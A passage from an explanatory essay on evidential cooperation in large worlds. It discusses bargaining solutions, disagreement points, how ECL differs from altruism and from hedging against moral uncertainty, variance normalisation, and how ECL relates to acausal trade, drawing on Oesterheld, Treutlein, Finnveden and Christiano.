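In that example, both types agree on how common each type is. The gains can be much smaller if agents of each type think that most others share their values. The table uses Treutlein's formulas for two types in otherwise identical positions to show how much each type gains compared with having no deal.

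| Chance that another agent shares one's values | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall quickly both because each agent spends less on a goal it thinks few others share and because it expects fewer agents to help with its own. Stuart Armstrong, who had found the same pattern in acausal trade, called it a "double decrease".

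The logarithmic figures are for agents with a billion units of resources each. An agent that uses a quarter of its resources for another goal gives up only about 1% of the value it could have produced for its own goal, and produces about 93% of the value it could have produced for the other goal by using everything for it. An agent's prospects under ECL therefore depend heavily on how quickly the returns to its own goal diminish.

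DiGiovanni suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the top one, because the same probabilities also reflect doubts about similarity.

These results also depend on strong assumptions. Treutlein assumes that the agents start from the same probabilities for how common each type is, and that they all know this, but considers this unrealistic for humans practising ECL. It is unclear how much agents would lose if some chose a different bargaining solution.

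### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution measures each party's gains relative to what would happen without a deal, which Treutlein calls the disagreement point. People who negotiate often know roughly what this is. Rebecca and Christopher, for example, had both said where they planned to send their money. Distant agents have to guess, and their guesses affect the terms of the deal.

For example, suppose that without a deal Alice would still spend 0.5 on Bob's goal out of kindness, leaving her with 9.5 and Bob with 4.16. The Nash solution would now have each of them spend about 2.45 on Bob's goal, giving Alice 10.1 instead of 11.3 and Bob 4.43 instead of 3.84. Alice's kindness would make the deal worse for her. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again, since the right terms depend on what Alice would have done without the deal. Bob can't ask her about that, whereas Victoria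 can at least ask Paul.

Agents may even disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Nguyen and Aldred imagine an agent that can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or give us nothing. We might think its default is to give us the free $1, while the agent thinks its default is to give nothing.

Each agent would pursue only its own values if their choices were independent, so this is the obvious starting point for a compromise. When there are more than two agents, the resulting compromise can be unstable because some of them may do better by making a separate deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 without a deal. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the third out.

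In that case, other deals exist that no group would want to leave. In another example, no deal can satisfy all three players. Without a deal, the first two get 5 each, and the third gets 15 because the first two's separate projects happen to benefit it. The first two could instead work on a goal they share and get 8 each, but this would leave the third with only 5. The third won't accept less than 15 and the other two won't accept less than 8 each, but no outcome provides both.

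Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against starting from what agents would get if they all pursued their own values. A possible alternative is to start from the most each agent could get if the others formed the coalitions that were worst for it, provided those coalitions wasted no gains and made no threats. In the last example, the third player could then no longer insist on 15, because the other two might cooperate without it. But an agent using this starting point would need to work out which coalitions distant strangers could form.

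## Is evidential cooperation altruism or a hedge against moral uncertainty?

ECL differs from both altruism and hedging against moral uncertainty in the agent's reasons for cooperating and in what would make the agent stop. The three could look alike to an observer, because an agent that keeps to a compromise with distant strangers may spend much of its effort on things it doesn't value. That could look like generosity, or like caution from someone who suspects their own moral view is wrong.

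### Caring about others and acting for their benefit

People call someone an altruist if they have other people's welfare among their goals, or if they act in ways that benefit others, whatever the reason. Oesterheld explains the difference with a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines two philosophers. One recommends the selfish choice of taking the best-paid job available, but only because he thinks this does the most good for society. The other recommends altruistic behavior, such as being kind, but only because he thinks kind people are happier and get further in life.

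Oesterheld says he cares about others for their own sake, and thinks most people do. Evolution may have produced this concern because it helped people spread their genes, but he thinks it is still genuine. Cooperation, superrational or otherwise, gives an agent a reason to help others even if it doesn't care about them. The suffering reducer helps the art lover because its choice is evidence that agents like her are relieving suffering. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post about ECL under its former name, similarly argues that an agent that properly looks for gains all value systems can share will also maximise the gains for its own values, if the assumptions behind ECL are correct.

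ECL and altruism can lead to the same preferences. Suppose two people on Earth face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A bystander who cares about neither of them would normally have no reason to prefer any outcome. But if she practises ECL, and the two players' values are equally common among distant cooperators, Oesterheld argues that she should act as if she wanted to maximise their total payoff. She would then rank mutual cooperation (4) above a single defection (3), and a single defection above mutual defection (2). Someone who cared equally about both players would rank the outcomes the same way.

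ECL can lead to what looks like self-sacrifice. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents who reason in the same way will soon share control of a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't know which flavor it makes. One of them likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each will be able to send themselves a portion of cake or send the other a portion 20% larger.

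Suppose a portion is worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other agent, and both flavours are equally likely. If each agent keeps their own portion, each can expect 1.5. If each sends their portion to the other, each can expect 1.8. They do best if all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. That agent then gets 2.2 portions, worth 4.4, so each can expect 2.2.

If the machine turns out to make vanilla, this policy requires the strawberry lover to give her cake away and get nothing, when she could have had a portion worth 1. An updateless agent would follow the policy even though she already knows it has worked out badly for her. An observer who saw only this act would probably think her generous, but she chose the policy because she expected it to get her more cake.

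### Drescher's argument that cooperation is the basis of morality

In *Good and Real*, Drescher uses this kind of reasoning to explain why we should be moral. As Oesterheld reports the argument, an agent with any goals, even entirely selfish ones, has a reason to help even agents too weak to repay it, because its choices are evidence about what others who reason the same way choose.

Drescher concludes that egoists have a reason to behave altruistically, and that cooperation of this kind is the basis of morality. He describes this as deriving "ought" from "is". Many philosophers since David Hume have doubted that this is possible, because facts about how things are don't seem to settle how they should be.

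Treating others as they would like, expecting similar agents to do the same, resembles the Golden Rule. It also resembles Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. Drescher believes that people already take such reasoning into account without having a theory of it. He thinks this makes them vulnerable to clever arguments for defecting, since they can't explain what is wrong with those arguments.

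Oesterheld accepts the resemblance but denies that the argument derives an "ought" from an "is". The argument starts from the goals an agent already has and concerns what the agent should do to achieve them. He compares this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, where the authorities punish people who are not good Catholics. She would do best to behave as if she had purely Catholic goals, but few philosophers would think she had found a new foundation for ethics.

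A defender of Drescher could reply that every agent has some goals, and that if his argument gave all agents a reason to behave well, whatever their goals, it would provide much of what people want from a theory of morality. This reply succeeds only if cooperation leads agents to help everyone who matters morally, whatever their own goals.

Oesterheld also objects that cooperation doesn't lead agents to help everyone who matters. An agent has a superrational reason to help only those who cooperate superrationally. He imagines Alice, a committed causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. Alice's choices give a superrational cooperator no reason to help her, yet few people would say that her suffering doesn't matter. Many philosophers favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Oesterheld considers roughly equivalent to defecting against a copy. Young children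 and most or all nonhuman animals don't reason superrationally either. Oesterheld cares about all of them for their own sake and assumes most people do too.

ECL can still give an agent an indirect reason to help beings that cannot cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding aliens who produce art but enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. He suspects that many people who care about distant aliens would care about the less intelligent ones too. Similarly, distant cooperators may dislike how humans treat animals, and if so, treating animals better would benefit those cooperators' values.

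But this reason depends on what distant cooperators want. If they lost interest in animals, an agent who helped animals only because of ECL would have no reason to continue. If enough of them enjoyed bullfighting, the agent might have a reason to hold bullfights. Neither case would sway someone who cares about animals for their own sake.

### A donation game for sadists

Drescher's argument also does not ensure that agents with bad goals behave well. Oesterheld shows this with a version of the donation game in which all twenty players are sadists who enjoy only torture. They all reason about such games in the same way, and instead of money they receive hours to torture a slave.

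If we replace each dollar in the original game with an hour of torturing people, a player who cooperates gives two hours to each of the other nineteen, and one who defects keeps five. The twenty players spend a total of 100 hours torturing people if they all defect, and 760 hours, or 38 each, if they all cooperate.

Each sadist gets far more of what it wants if everyone cooperates, so by the same reasoning as before, cooperating is its rational choice, but defecting is morally better. Oesterheld points out that decision theories, at least as philosophers currently discuss them, are about how to achieve goals and don't evaluate the goals. Someone could combine a decision theory with the correct moral view and call the result a theory of rational choice, but a sadist would achieve its own goals better by not following that theory.

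Oesterheld introduces the game to answer a different objection to ECL. Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, think any rational agent who investigated morality would eventually discover them. If so, perhaps all agents with the right decision theory would end up with the same values and have little need to compromise. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely, since agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. His example is Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that more than causal effects matter in decisions but have significantly different values.

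If values and decision theories are largely independent, some distant cooperators may have values that we find repugnant. A compromise that gave weight to every cooperator's values would give some weight to a sadist's values, although agents who hate torture might be numerous enough to outweigh the sadists. Someone who cares about others' welfare, by contrast, can refuse to count a wish to torture people.

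### Why an evidential cooperator must care about distant events

ECL doesn't require agents to be kind, but it does require them to care about what happens in places they will never see. A sadist who wanted torture to happen in those places could benefit, but one who cared only about its own pleasure would gain nothing.

This condition rules out pure egoists, whom Drescher hoped to persuade, at least if they care about nothing beyond their own lives. But it allows some agents that most people would consider selfish or strange. The queen who wants only paperclips meets the condition if she cares about paperclips in other universes, even though she doesn't care about anyone's welfare.

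Most people probably meet this condition to some extent. Oesterheld notes that people in rich countries would usually save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but give relatively little to charity and tend to prefer local causes, even though their money would achieve more in poor countries. He infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what happens nearby.

An agent that cares less about distant events has less to gain from ECL. The suffering reducer could produce 100 units for the art lover's values or 1 for its own, and we assumed that she could likewise produce 100 units for its values or 1 for her own. If it cares as much about suffering on her planet as on its own, cooperating is worthwhile when its evidential influence over her is above 0.01. If it gives suffering on her planet only a twentieth of the weight, her help is worth 5 units to it, and its influence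 must be above 0.2. Among humans, those who care about distant events, and so have the most to gain from ECL, are likely to be unusually altruistic.

### How an altruist would weigh other people's wishes

The altruistic view most like ECL is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Someone who applied it to the whole multiverse would add up the preferences of distant agents much as Oesterheld recommends. He considers promoting preference utilitarianism as a substitute for ECL, but doubts that this should be a priority, because the two differ in several ways.

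ECL counts only the preferences of superrational cooperators. A preference utilitarian counts the preferences of a much wider group, which might include all sentient beings. If that group includes creatures with very simple minds, there may be so many of them that their preferences outweigh everyone else's.

ECL also gives more weight to the powerful. Oesterheld says that in a compromise, a billionaire's interests would usually count for orders of magnitude more than a beggar's. Suppose a millionaire and a beggar agreed to give each other's preferences equal weight. The millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get very little in return, so she would have no reason to accept. Most preference utilitarians would consider it wrong to give the beggar less weight just because he has less to offer.

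Preference utilitarians would also have no particular reason to spread the idea of ECL or to make sure future people reason correctly about decision theory. Oesterheld thinks these may be among the most useful things an evidential cooperator can do, since they could lead more agents to cooperate.

### Giving weight to moral views that might be right

Moral uncertainty provides a different reason to serve values other than one's own. A common proposal for dealing with it is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a particular moral view. An agent multiplies the act's choiceworthiness under each view by its credence in that view (how likely it thinks the view is to be right), and adds up the results. For two views with credences *p* and 1 − *p*, this gives

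expected choiceworthiness = *p* × (choiceworthiness under view 1) + (1 − *p*) × (choiceworthiness under view 2).

Hedging against moral uncertainty is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, except that the agent is unsure about morality instead of the weather.

Oesterheld compares ECL to Evan Williams's dissertation on which policies to adopt if we don't know which moral theory is correct. Williams assumes that everyone has some unreliable access to the moral truth. He therefore defends policies such as democracy and liberty, which give more influence to other people who may have recognised moral truths that we have missed. Oesterheld reaches many similar conclusions, but he would give other people more influence because distant cooperators may share their goals. So he would favour people whose values are typical of distant cooperators, whether or not those people have any insight into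 morality.

He doesn't believe in the kind of moral truth Williams has in mind. As a non-cognitivist, he doesn't think moral theories can be objectively true or false. He still has doubts about his own values, such as how much insect suffering should matter to him, but his case for compromise doesn't depend on them.

### The same sum with different weights

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness and one that practises ECL can both end up maximising a weighted sum, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps explain why. Suppose we combine several rankings of outcomes into one, and require that if all of them rate one option at least as highly as another, the combined ranking does too. If all the rankings, including the combined one, meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, the theorem implies that the combined ranking must be a weighted sum of the others.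 Oesterheld applies this to the preferences of different agents, but it also applies to the rankings of different moral views.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own values. The same formula can therefore lead to very different recommendations. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts. Act A scores 10 on its own values and 0 on another set of values, while act B scores 6 and 8. The agent is 90% confident that its own values are right, and half of the relevant distant cooperators share them.

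| | Own values | Other values | Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 | Cooperation weights of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act A** | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| **Act B** | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 7 |

An agent that is only hedging against its own moral error should choose A, while one that is cooperating should choose B. With these scores, B is better whenever the other values have a weight of more than a third, so a morally uncertain agent would also choose B if it were less sure of its own view.

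The totals also mean different things. The 6.2 in the table is how good the agent should expect B to be, given its doubts about which values are right, while the 7 doesn't depend on those doubts. Suppose all the cooperators choose alike, and those with the other values face a mirror-image choice and can produce 8 units for this agent's values by giving up 4 of their own. If all of them compromise, half produce 6 units each for this agent's values and the other half produce 8, for an average of 7. If none do, half produce 10 and the other half produce 0, for an average of 5. The agent should therefore expect more of what it values if it chooses B, even when it is certain that the other values are worthless.

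If the cooperators are not evenly split, the weights should reflect how common each set of values is. Both sides benefit from the compromise only if each makes up between a third and two-thirds of the cooperators. If some have more resources than others, we should count their resources instead of the number of agents. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* similarly recommends that each value system should benefit in proportion to how common and how powerful its supporters are.

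The agent's choice may also be weak evidence about agents with different values. Suppose there are only two agents, one with each set of values. The first gives up 4 units by choosing B and should expect to gain 8Δ, where Δ is its influence over the other, so it should choose B only if Δ is above 0.5. In effect, it multiplies the weight of the other agent's values by Δ. If agents correlate much more with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects, this would shift the weights back towards the agent's own values.

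A morally uncertain agent with good reasons for its own view can reasonably give that view most of the weight. Oesterheld argues that a cooperator should not favour its own values in this way. Suppose two agents in the same position can each either take an amount for themselves or give the other slightly more. If both give their own values extra weight, both take the smaller amount, although they would do better if both gave. Unless the weights are impartial, some of the gains from cooperating are lost.

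Evidential cooperators also face uncertainty because they don't know what distant agents value. One objection is that we can never know enough about other values to give them any weight. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth shared them, that might be a reason to expect them elsewhere, but people disagree about values, so we have no reason to think ours are special. An agent could give other values a weight of 0.5 because it thinks a given cooperator has a 50% chance of holding them. This probability is about what someone else values, and it could stay the same however confident the agent became that those values were wrong.

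### Putting different values on the same scale

Adding the scores in the table requires assuming that one unit means the same for both sets of values. As with Alice and Bob, changing the units for one set could change the result. An agent therefore needs to choose a scale before adding the scores, whether they come from moral views or from other agents.

Oesterheld thinks the obvious method, scoring the worst outcome as 0 and the best as 1 for each set of values, can be unfair. He describes an agent who cares above all about something that is hardly ever possible, and another who divides all outcomes into good and bad. On most days, no act could change the first agent's score by more than a small fraction of a unit, while many could move the second agent's score from 0 to 1, so the second agent would nearly always get its way.

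Variance normalisation instead gives each set of values the same variance, or spread, by dividing the scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. The first agent scores one of them as 1 and the rest as 0 (ignoring its minor preferences), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1. The second scores half of them as 1 and half as 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalisation, one unit on the first agent's original scale counts about five times as much as one unit on the second's. The first agent will still rarely get what it wants, but its preferences will count for more when its favoured outcome is possible.

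We should calculate the variance over a wide range of outcomes, not just those of the choice at hand. If we rescaled the scores using only acts A and B, the difference between them would be the same size for both sets of values, and a cooperator who weighted the two sets equally would be indifferent. Yet B gains 8 units for the other values and loses only 4 for the cooperator's own. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* therefore describes the method as using how much is commonly at stake for each value system.

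Oesterheld considers variance normalisation the most promising way to set the weights in ECL. He learned about it mainly from William MacAskill's 2014 thesis on moral uncertainty, and he cites a result by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives every party the same voting power.

But a method that is fair to moral views may not suit agents, because agents can refuse to take part in a compromise. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* supports variance normalisation partly because it gives agents whose values are hard to benefit a reason to join. Treutlein's example showed that variance normalisation can also leave an agent worse off than if it had refused. This is a serious problem for ECL, because agents who expect to lose have no reason to cooperate. It is less of a problem for moral uncertainty, where a single agent weighs the views and the compromise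 doesn't have to benefit each of them.

### What would make each agent stop

The table shows how agents with different motives would respond to each of four pieces of news. Each agent has been serving values other than its own. The altruist cares about other agents for their own sake, and the moral trader has exchanged favours with a particular partner.

| What the agent learns | Altruist | Morally uncertain agent | Moral trader | Evidential cooperator |
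|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It is alone in the universe** | Has nobody to help | Keeps hedging | Has nobody to trade with | Stops |
| **Its own values are right** | Keeps helping | Stops hedging | Keeps trading | Keeps cooperating |
| **The beneficiary is no cooperator** | Keeps helping | Keeps hedging | Stops | Stops, unless cooperators elsewhere share the beneficiary's values |
| **The others have already defected** | Keeps helping | Keeps hedging | Stops, unless it feels bound by a promise | Stops, unless it is updateless |

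The morally uncertain agent keeps promoting art even if it is alone, because art might be valuable even if nobody else exists to value it. Oesterheld mentions the possibility of being alone when he discusses whether to build a compromise directly into an AI's goals. An AI that instead worked out for itself that it should cooperate could stop wasting resources on other agents if it found that none existed.

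An evidential cooperator that learns its own values are right should keep compromising only if other cooperators still hold different values. If it also learned that all rational agents eventually come to share its values, as some moral realists believe, it would have much less reason to compromise.

The moral trader and the evidential cooperator respond similarly to a beneficiary who doesn't cooperate. But the evidential cooperator may still help a willing partner who has nothing to offer, as in the donation ladder, while the trader gains nothing from such a partner.

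Oesterheld cites prisoner's dilemma experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which others later repeated. When participants learned that the other player had defected, 97% of them defected. When they learned that the other player had cooperated, 84% still defected. But when they didn't know the other player's choice, only 63% defected.

Concern for the other player doesn't explain this pattern well. An altruist would have as much reason to cooperate after learning the other player's choice as before, and someone who wanted to return a favour would have more reason to cooperate after learning that the other player had done so. We would expect this pattern if some participants treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence becomes useless once they know what the other player did.

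Oesterheld also cites a study by Fischer (2009), in which people's cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma correlated with how likely they thought the other player was to make the same choice. But the usual explanation of Shafir and Tversky's results is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

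## Where do the boundaries blur?

Evidential cooperation and acausal trade overlap enough that people who work on them disagree about which is a form of the other. Oesterheld is willing to treat superrationality as a special case of acausal trade, but he also says that traders who mirror each other's strategies can be seen as creating a correlation between their decisions. On that view, trade is one way to produce the correlation that superrational agents already have.

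A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post prefers this second classification, with acausal trade as a special case of superrationality. The commenter also doubts that ECL and acausal trade are really different, because ECL seems to need recursive reasoning too. Thinking about ECL can break the correlation it relies on, so the suffering reducer's decision process has to be correlated with the art lover's even when both take the correlation into account. The art lover's process may include thoughts about the suffering reducer's, so the commenter expects the search for a consistent answer to look much like acausal trade.

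In reply, Nguyen admitted to having tried and failed to settle how ECL and acausal trade are related. Nguyen's intuition was that ECL relies on a correlation between one's own decision and the other agent's decision, while acausal trade relies on a correlation between one's own decision and the other agent's prediction of it. This difference might not be fundamental, but Nguyen thought it mattered in practice, partly because agents seem to have less control over their predictions than over their decisions.

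Nguyen accepted that ECL is often somewhat recursive but denied that it has to be, since one could in principle "do ECL with rocks". If an agent wanted a rock to fall, and its decision to help were evidence that the rock would fall, an evidentialist would count this as a reason to help. Nobody can make an acausal trade with a rock, because a rock doesn't predict anything.

The rock example shows that the evidential argument needs only a difference between two probabilities, but not that anyone could have good grounds for believing there is one. Nguyen called the beliefs required "pretty weird". In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden assumes that agents' decisions correlate only because they might be following similar algorithms, and warns that his results probably wouldn't hold for unjustified correlations. So Nguyen is right that recursion isn't part of the definition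 of ECL, but the commenter is right that an agent may need some recursive reasoning to justify its estimate of Δ.

ECL may not require much modeling of other agents' reasoning. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden counts "decide what to do using this method" as an action. If the argument for a method doesn't mention anyone's particular circumstances, one agent's decision to adopt it is plausibly analogous to another's. The reducer can then ask what follows if agents like it adopt the method, without working through what the art lover thinks the reducer thinks. This only shifts the difficulty, though, since other agents might use a slightly different method.

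ECL is a form of acausal trade only if we stretch the definition of trade to include cases where neither side makes its help conditional on the other's. Calling acausal trade a form of superrationality also stretches a definition, because some traders don't rely on the evidence their choices provide. Paul Christiano points out that even an agent that follows causal decision theory can have a reason to trade if its partner's reasoning is so detailed that the agent might itself be part of a simulation.

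Suppose the art lover runs one perfect simulation of the reducer and helps only if the simulated reducer does. A causalist reducer can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. If it is the simulation, helping causes the art lover to produce 100 units for its values. If it is real, it gives up 1 unit by helping. From causal effects alone, the reducer therefore expects helping to gain it 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 units, provided it would still care about the outside world if it were simulated.

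### The same influence from different sources

For an evidentialist, the condition for cooperating, *b*Δ > *c*, is the same whatever produces the influence. Suppose the art lover predicts the reducer's choice with 80% accuracy and does whatever she predicts it will do. She helps with probability 0.8 if the reducer helps and 0.2 if it doesn't, so Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Δ is also 0.6 if she has no model of the reducer but reasons so similarly that she makes the same choice 80% of the time.

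Doubts about whether two agents are linked at all can lead to the same numbers. *Appendix*, a note on what to do when one is unsure of the link, treats two decisions as either completely linked or independent. Let α be the probability that they are linked, and Γ the probability that the other agent cooperates if they aren't. Then

P(C|C) = α + Γ(1 − α) and P(C|D) = Γ(1 − α), so Δ = α.

If α is 0.6 and Γ is 0.5, the two probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

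In some games, whether to cooperate depends not only on how likely the players are to be linked, so that they make the same choice, but also on how likely an unlinked player is to cooperate. In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If α is the probability that the players are linked and Γ is the probability that an unlinked player cooperates, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when α is more than (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ). This threshold rises from 1/3 when an unlinked player would certainly defect to 1/2 when they would certainly cooperate, because defecting gains a player $2 if the other cooperates but only $1 if the other defects. In games where cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does, such as the donation game, Γ doesn't affect the threshold.

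New information affects influence from similarity and influence from prediction differently. In the table, Δ starts at 0.6 in both cases, and the art lover's only link to the reducer is the one each column describes.

| What the reducer learns about the art lover | Δ if she reasons similarly | Δ if she mirrors a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **She has no model of the reducer** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **She makes decisions in an unrelated way** | 0 | 0.6 |
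| **Her predictions are right 90% of the time** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **She ignores her predictions half the time** | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **She has already helped** | 0 | 0 |

The reducer can strengthen the second kind of influence by making itself easier to predict, but this doesn't strengthen the first kind. It can lose the first kind by thinking about the problem in a way that she doesn't, even if she can still predict it just as accurately. As at the post office, the reducer loses both kinds if it learns her choice, unless it is updateless.

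Real agents might influence each other through similarity and prediction at once. Finnveden had to exclude prediction to study similarity alone, so he assumes that nothing Alice does can affect what Bob observes or believes about her, except through her influence on the one choice Bob is making. An assumption like this makes the two mechanisms easy to separate in a model, but agents who know something about each other may not be able to tell how much of their influence comes from similarity and how much from prediction.

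### Three reasons to cooperate

Christiano separates the two with a game in which the players may also care about each other. Two civilizations glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means taking a 1% risk of dying and defecting exposes the other player to a 2% risk. Each therefore has a 1% chance of dying if both cooperate and a 2% chance if both defect.

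Christiano calls the three reasons to cooperate kindness, correlation and reciprocity:

- *K* is how much a player values the other's survival, compared with their own.
- *C* is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if the player does, because they make decisions in similar ways.
- *R* is the further increase that arises because the other player predicts the choice and responds to it.

Cooperating costs the player a 1% risk of death. It spares the other player a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × *K*, and it makes the other more likely to spare the player the same risk, which is worth 2% × (*C* + *R*). Cooperating is therefore better when 2% × (*R* + *C* + *K*) > 1%, or

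*R* + *C* + *K* > 0.5.

For example, a player with *K* = 0.2, *C* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.25 should cooperate, although none of these would be enough alone. The sum, 0.55, is slightly too high, because a kind player would also regret the 1% risk that the other player takes by cooperating. Including that regret reduces the sum to 0.515.

Christiano thinks *C* is probably above zero but may be extremely small, because a player who has watched other people play such games would already know much of what they could learn from their own choice. He expects *R* to be small for civilizations like ours, which can't predict strangers well. *R* also depends on whether the other player would reward cooperation.

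A commenter questioned whether correlation and reciprocity are separate. People may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons. An inherited tendency to be kind is then a sort of prediction about strangers, even if nobody works it out at the time. The commenter suggested that one could pick a moment and count everything an agent knew before it as correlation and all its later thinking about the other player as reciprocity, but this cut-off is convenient rather than natural. Christiano's *R* and *C* are still useful because, as the table above shows, better predictions increase only one of them.

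### Correlation and kindness in a large world

Christiano associates ECL with an interaction between correlation and kindness. Suppose many pairs of players face this game across a very large universe. One player's decision to cooperate is then evidence that many others are cooperating, and these effects matter far more than that player's own game. The benefits go to the other players' opponents, who are in effect a random sample of all players. The costs fall on those who cooperate, who tend to be the ones most correlated with the player deciding. Cooperating is better when

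2 × (average *C*) × (average *K*) > average of (*C* × *K*).

If a player cares equally about everyone, the right side is the average *C* times the average *K*, so the condition holds however small the correlations are. It can fail for a mostly selfish player. Suppose someone cares only about the 1% of players who closely resemble them, with a *C* of 0.5 for these and 0.01 for everyone else. The left side is then about 0.0003 and the right side is 0.005. Cooperating would lead the players they care about to take risks mainly for the benefit of players they don't care about.

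Another commenter objected that this isn't what people usually mean by ECL, which requires an agent to care about what happens in the other player's universe but not about the other player's welfare. Someone else pointed out that an agent who wants only paperclips also has a reason to practise ECL. Christiano replied that survival was just an example of what a player might care about, and that a paperclip maker might care about the fate of other paperclip makers. The other commenter found this misleading and preferred to say that an agent has to care about what happens far away, for instance by wanting paperclips to exist there too.

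"Kindness" is a misleading name for what ECL needs, because *K* need not involve concern for anyone's welfare. For the paperclip maker, *K* is 1 for other paperclip makers and 0 for everyone else. Rearranging the condition shows that the paperclip maker should cooperate if its influence over other paperclip makers is less than twice its average influence over all players. Christiano's formula is therefore open to DiGiovanni's worry that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values.

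Reciprocity can also draw on the other two. Suppose the other player can tell only that a person is one of a million who tend to overthink things. If one of them decides to cooperate, that decision by itself would raise the player's estimate of how likely any of them is to cooperate by just one in a million. But if the decision is also evidence that 1% more of the million will cooperate, a well-informed player's estimate should rise by one percentage point.

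If each of the million faces an opponent who mirrors this estimate, about 10,000 more opponents will cooperate, which saves about 200 of the million. The 10,000 extra cooperators each take a 1% risk, so about 100 of them die. Someone who cares equally about everyone in the group should therefore cooperate, even though nobody could have predicted that particular person's choice.

This case mixes ECL and acausal trade more clearly than anything either side of the classification dispute described. As in trade, the opponents' help depends on a prediction. But the prediction is about a large group, and the person deciding can influence it only because their choice is evidence about the rest of the group. Christiano thinks the step from ignorance about a person to beliefs about a group is the shakiest part, and more plausible for updateless agents. He also says there is a good chance his basic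 picture is completely wrong.

### When influence runs one way

Agents who have some evidence about each other may not have equal influence over each other. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether the person on their right paid, though the first to choose gets a random report. Alice usually knows Carol's choice already, so her own choice tells her little more about it. But she doesn't know the choice of Bob, who sits on her left. She should therefore send Carol money, even though she has almost no influence over Carol, because doing so is evidence that Bob will send money to her.

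Finnveden then lets each person send $3 to either or both of the others, at a cost of $1 per transfer. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice, with no influence in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, she has evidence that Bob is sending money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, she has evidence that Bob is sending money to Alice, so she can expect to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. By the same reasoning, Bob and Carol also do best to send money to the person who can influence them.

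To apply this rule, Alice must know how much influence Carol thinks she has. Finnveden imagines that each person can pay $0.10 to find out whether someone has complete influence over the next person or none, and that the two are equally likely. Alice could check her own influence over Bob and send money only if she has some. But Bob would then send her money only if he has influence over Carol, so Alice would expect to gain $0.15. If she instead checks whether Carol has influence over her, Bob's matching policy is to send her money whenever she has influence over him. She then pays $0.60 on average, including the cost of checking, and expects to receive $1.50.

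Evidential cooperators can therefore benefit from investigating each other, as traders do, but they should look for different things. Finnveden warns that estimating Carol's influence over Alice using knowledge of what Alice had chosen would predictably make that influence disappear. Alice wants evidence that shows who is linked to whom without revealing what anyone has decided.

Asymmetry also affects the terms of a compromise. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can give Alice any amount he likes. Each thinks that following a joint policy makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob sends $2.33, both can expect to gain about $0.17. In general, if at least one of them can adjust how much they give, a deal that benefits both exists whenever

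(Alice's influence × Bob's influence) × (Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage) > 1,

where leverage is how much an agent benefits the other for each unit it gives up. For Alice and Bob, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

In a large world, agents also have to consider others who share their values. Suppose Alice wants paperclips and can make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip, while Bob wants staples and can make one paperclip with the resources he needs for one staple. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06. A deal requires a product above 1, so none is possible.

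Now suppose there are vast numbers of agents like each of them, and each has an influence of 0.2 over others with the same values. The main downside of cooperating is then that more agents with the same values also give up their own projects, so Finnveden divides each side's influence over the other group by its influence over its own. This gives (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is now possible. Changing the size of the groups or halving all the influences wouldn't affect this result. But if influence across the two groups fell below about 0.08 while influence within each stayed at 0.2, no deal would benefit both. The calculation assumes that all agents in a group have the same beliefs about their influence and that everyone knows this.

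### Simulations with other purposes

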